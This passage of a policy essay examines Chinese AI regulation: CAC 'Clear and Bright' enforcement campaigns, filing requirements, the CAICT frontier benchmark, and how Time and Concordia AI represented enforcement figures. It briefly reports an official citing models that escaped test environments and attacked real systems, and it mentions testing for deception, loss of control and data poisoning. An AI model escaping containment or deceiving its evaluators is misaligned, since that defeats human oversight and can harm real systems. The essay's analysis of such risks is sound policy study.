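That explanation is now less convincing. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, an official of the Party office that doubles as the CAC, listed five AI risks at a press conference. Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang urged high vigilance against "extreme loss of control" and cited recent cases in which models escaped test environments and attacked real systems. Wang also warned that AI makes it easier to enter the fields of biology and genetics. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, named loss-of-control and "AIxBio" risks in the headline of its brief on the speech. However, Wang presented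 the biological risk as a danger to research ethics and did not mention weapons.

Two weeks later a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assesses the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. According to Yicai, spokesperson Guo Jiakun pointed to the suggestions in Framework 3.0, published the day before, and did not describe any test. So Ng's condition, that regulators become concerned, has been at least partly met. The requirement that was supposed to follow has not appeared, but three months is too short to show that it never will.

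China does have frontier testing outside the filing process. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. According to ChinAI, companies may register to have their models assessed and receive certificates. A company with a worrying model can choose not to register. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, according to Issue 26 of Concordia's newsletter. Still, the benchmark gives regulators a set of tests they could make compulsory, which they lacked in 2023.

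A compulsory frontier test would also need a different design from the current assessment. A 90% pass rate makes sense for offensive remarks, but a few detailed answers about making a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster. Evaluators would need to measure what a model can do with its safeguards removed, especially if the developer plans to publish its weights. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy.

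Adding questions to the filing also would not change which models have to file, so developers would still not have to run the test on models they only use in-house or release as open weights.

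## What happens to services that break the rules?

If an AI service breaks the rules in China, officials may summon the company, give it a deadline to fix the problem or have the product removed from app stores. The CAC used all three measures in November 2025 against apps that had failed to label AI-generated content, according to *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. The CAC does much of its enforcement through campaigns that target named abuses for several months. Two of these, launched in April 2025 and April 2026, focused on AI. Their published results cover deepfake tools, unlabelled content and unregistered services, but include no action against a developer over frontier risks.

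The executive summary of Concordia AI's 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* doesn't mention penalties, and neither does Ng in the talk based on it. According to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, the 2025 edition calls the "campaign-style enforcement" of the CAC and the Ministry of Science and Technology "selective and uneven". Concordia AI released the 2026 edition eight days after the CAC published the first results of that year's campaign, which probably left no time to analyse them.

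### How a campaign works

Both AI campaigns belong to a regular series called "Clear and Bright" (清朗), which the CAC uses to clean up the Chinese internet. The CAC begins each campaign with a notice that lists the abuses and sets a schedule. The 2025 campaign was to last three months (Wininger, 2025, *China Launches Special Campaign*). Its first phase covered illegal AI applications and the labelling of AI-generated content. The second covered particular kinds of harmful content, such as AI-generated rumours.

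Provincial offices carry out the campaign in different ways. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* (2025), Beijing opened a reporting channel, Jiangsu screened and blocked risky web domains, and Tianjin set up security monitoring for AI models.

Online platforms do much of the searching and deleting. In 2025 Weibo took down tutorials and products, while Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, ran simulated attacks. China Media Project notes that the CAC's 2025 totals combine the work of provincial offices with "internal policing" by social media apps. The totals therefore measure content moderation, which large platforms in other countries also do, as well as state punishment.

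Under this arrangement, the CAC depends on the biggest AI companies to enforce rules that they must also obey, because Alibaba and Tencent both develop leading models and run platforms.

| Results | AI products | Items of content | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase (published 20 June) | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase (published 6 July) | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
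| 2026, probably second phase (reported 1 September) | 2,400 | over 5.6 million | 49,000 |

### The 2025 campaign and the article in *Time*

Brian Tse cited the 2025 total in his *Time* opinion piece *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S* as part of his evidence against the belief that China doesn't care about AI safety. He wrote that regulators had "recently removed over 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market".

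Three other accounts of the same announcement are less definite about what happened to the products. *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*, a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, says that regulators "addressed issues with" them. Jiang (2025), in the China Daily article *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, writes that the office "dealt with" the violations. China Media Project uses "handled". Digital Policy Alert, however, says "removed", which matches Tse's reading.

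The vaguer translations are probably closer to the Chinese. In the equivalent passage of its 2026 results, reproduced in a law firm digest listed under 解 and colleagues, the CAC used the verb 处置, which means to deal with something and doesn't specify how. The same passage uses 下架, which means taking a product off the shelves, for some AI goods and datasets, so the CAC evidently distinguishes between the two. In the labelling cases of November 2025, dealing with an app could mean anything from a meeting with officials to removal.

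Tse may still be right about most of the products. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai's regulator had about 2,700 AI agents taken down between late April and mid-June. If the national total was counted the same way, Shanghai's removals alone make up more than three quarters of it.

But that would also change what the figure means, because the national total includes mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat) and agents, which can be as simple as a customised chatbot someone sets up on another company's platform. A reader of *Time* would more likely imagine regulators withdrawing 3,500 separate commercial products.

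The CAC's published totals don't show how many cases involved deepfakes, missing labels or missing filings. CGTN names face-swapping, voice cloning and unlabelled content as the campaign's targets. Shanghai pursued six types of violation, including unregistered AI services and "one-click undress" tools, which turn a photograph of a person into a fake nude. TechNode reports that three services in the city faced penalties for failing to meet registration requirements. By then Shanghai had 82 registered large models and 87 registered applications. Registration failures seem to have been a small part of the campaign there, though Shanghai may not be typical.

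None of the targets was a frontier risk. Deepfakes and undress tools seriously harm the people in the pictures, and a government that acts against them is taking one kind of AI safety seriously. Tse's article also cites the growth of research on frontier AI safety, but the 3,500 products have nothing to do with that research. Some of Tse's other evidence is more relevant to frontier risks. Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks from AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and China's national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.

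The campaign also missed much of what it targeted. China Media Project found a mini-app called "Many of You" that could still clone a person's voice and match their lips to it. One user showed that it could make a convincing deepfake of a passer-by from less than two minutes of material. Chinese-language undress and face-swapping software remained easy to find on Telegram, a foreign messaging app beyond the CAC's direct control. Meanwhile, Tencent appears to have removed videos explaining how to reach ChatGPT, which China blocks, so the campaign served to control information as well as protect victims.

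### The 2026 campaign

The campaign that the CAC announced on 30 April 2026 was longer and applied more directly to the companies that build models. It would run for four months in two stages, according to *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, GMT8 Press' translation of the announcement. It covered providers of large models (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that regulators would check whether large models complied with registration rules and had safety review mechanisms. They would also target disinformation, violations of minors' rights, distorted versions of classic literature, and "digital swill", the official term for low-grade AI content.

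The first phase covered four problems: models without the required filing or registration, weak safety filters on AI platforms, missing labels, and data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading material for AI systems to absorb. By 6 July the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, and had taken down over 1,300 AI goods and nine open-source datasets. The datasets are the only items in these totals that developers might use to train a model. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) repeats the previous year's translation problem by reporting that China "removed" all the products.

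The number of products was four times as high as in the first phase of 2025. The 2026 phase ran for nearly ten weeks and the earlier one for just over seven, so the weekly rate roughly tripled. Many more AI products existed by 2026, and the campaign had a broader list of targets, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the CAC had become stricter.

Five well-known companies appear in the July results, and it is easy to mistake their role. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) describes the investigation in its title as "involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu, and DeepSeek", which makes them look like offenders. The Chinese summary in the law firm digest presents them as good examples, platforms that "actively" carried out their responsibilities:

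- Huawei added checks on filings and labels to its app store.
- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its matching of digital fingerprints, which helps it recognise known content.
- Zhipu built a moderation model that handles several types of media.
- Xiyu, the company behind MiniMax, identified and blocked people using AI to write viruses and phishing software.
- DeepSeek added software that detects anomalies while it collects and prepares training data.

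The summary attributes no violation or sanction to any of the five. Among the results, Xiyu's measure comes closest to addressing a frontier risk, since Concordia's reports track the danger of AI helping with cyberattacks. It shows that the CAC welcomes efforts to stop this kind of misuse. However, viruses and phishing are also ordinary crimes, and the case involved a company blocking its users rather than regulators penalising a developer for releasing a model with dangerous abilities.

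The second phase moved back towards content and the people who post it, targeting false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors and organised groups of paid commenters. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, gives figures that are probably from this phase, because the subjects match and its count of 2,400 apps is too low to cover the whole campaign. Compared with the first phase, the number of products fell by more than four fifths and the number of accounts nearly doubled.

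Users have also faced many of the penalties in labelling cases outside the two campaigns. In November 2025 the CAC reported that platforms had dealt with more than 11,000 accounts that impersonated public figures, part of a drive against using AI fakes to sell things in livestreams and videos. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) puts the total for a February 2026 drive at 13,421 accounts and over 543,000 pieces of content. The OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that authorities had removed more than 98,000 accounts by early May. These figures may overlap, so adding them could count some accounts twice. They show that someone who posts an unlabelled AI video in China risks losing the account.

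### Do the rules matter if the Party can ignore them?

Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, expected specific requirements in China's AI rules, such as labels and security assessments, to change how companies build AI products in China and to spread abroad as the default settings of Chinese exports. Some foreign analysts and policymakers dismiss the rules, arguing that the text of a regulation is unimportant because Xi and the Party have unchecked power to disregard it. Sheehan accepts that this view is "rooted in an aspect of reality" but thinks it overlooks what the rules require.

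This was largely a prediction, since the generative AI rules were still a draft when Sheehan wrote in July 2023. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) reviewed the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They found that the rules had pushed platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations, but that many provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

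The labelling cases of November 2025 fit this pattern. The CAC faulted apps for technical failures, such as leaving the provider's name or a content number out of a file's metadata. An inspector can check for that in minutes, and a company can fix it. So Sheehan's reply holds for precise requirements, but much less for the slogans that surround them.

It doesn't fully answer the sceptics, though, because a rule that changes products while leaders want it enforced may not be enforced next year. Singer and Sheehan themselves describe a cycle in which the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and relaxes when it feels behind. Between 2020 and 2022, the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, halted the stock market launch of its affiliate Ant Group, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States.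 After ChatGPT appeared and the economy weakened, they eased off to help Chinese companies catch up. The same cycle could weaken enforcement of any future rules on frontier risks, because the pressure to relax is greatest when Chinese developers are behind their competitors.

### Large developers and small ones

The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 shows that size doesn't protect a Chinese technology company once the leadership turns against it. But those cases concerned competition, finance and data, not the rules on generative AI. In the results of the AI campaigns, regulators mention the large developers as helpers and mostly don't name the products they dealt with. China Media Project noted that in 2025 the provincial offices gave no specific examples of what they had rooted out.

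Big AI companies have faced public criticism on other grounds. The OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps* (2025) records that in May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps for illegally collecting personal data, including Zhipu's chatbot Qingyan and Moonshot's Kimi. Regulators were clearly willing to embarrass prominent developers, but this case concerned privacy and came from a body other than the CAC. Fourteen months later, the CAC was citing Zhipu as a good example.

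None of this proves favouritism. Large developers employ compliance staff, have usually completed their filings, and have more to lose from a suspension, so they probably break the rules less often than somebody selling an undress app. To show unequal treatment, a researcher would need cases in which a large company and a small one committed the same violation and received different sanctions. The CAC doesn't publish enough detail for that comparison. This secrecy is also a weakness because companies can't learn from past cases what penalty to expect for a given violation.

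*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that enforcement may vary between places because local officials advance by delivering growth and investment, which gives them reason to shield a prized AI company from national rules. The essay cites air pollution as a precedent. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. For AI, the essay only suggests where this might happen, such as Anhui, the home of the speech technology company iFlytek. The rewards that cities pay for successful filings make the concern more plausible, but they are not evidence that officials overlook violations.

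Although Shanghai has a large AI industry to protect, its regulator reported removing over 820,000 illegal posts in 2025, equal to about 85% of the national total that the CAC published eight days later. The 1,400 accounts it reported equal about 38% of the national figure. Shanghai may count differently from the CAC. The platforms its regulator directed to clean up, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD, are also based there, so the city's figures could reflect a national problem. If the counts are comparable, enforcement was uneven because one AI hub did far more than the rest of the country.

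Concordia's statements on enforcement differ in emphasis. The report calls it "selective and uneven", while Tse, writing in *Time* the same year, cited the campaign's total of 3,500 products as a sign of seriousness. Both can be true, since a regulator can act against thousands of products and still choose its targets unevenly. But in the opening argument in *Time*, Tse gives American readers only the favourable account and doesn't mention what the products had done wrong.

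Concordia also reports on dangers that the campaigns leave out. On 12 August 2026, during the second phase, it announced in a newsletter headline that risk indices on its testing platform had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The CAC's list of targets for that phase had no category under which it could have acted on such a result.
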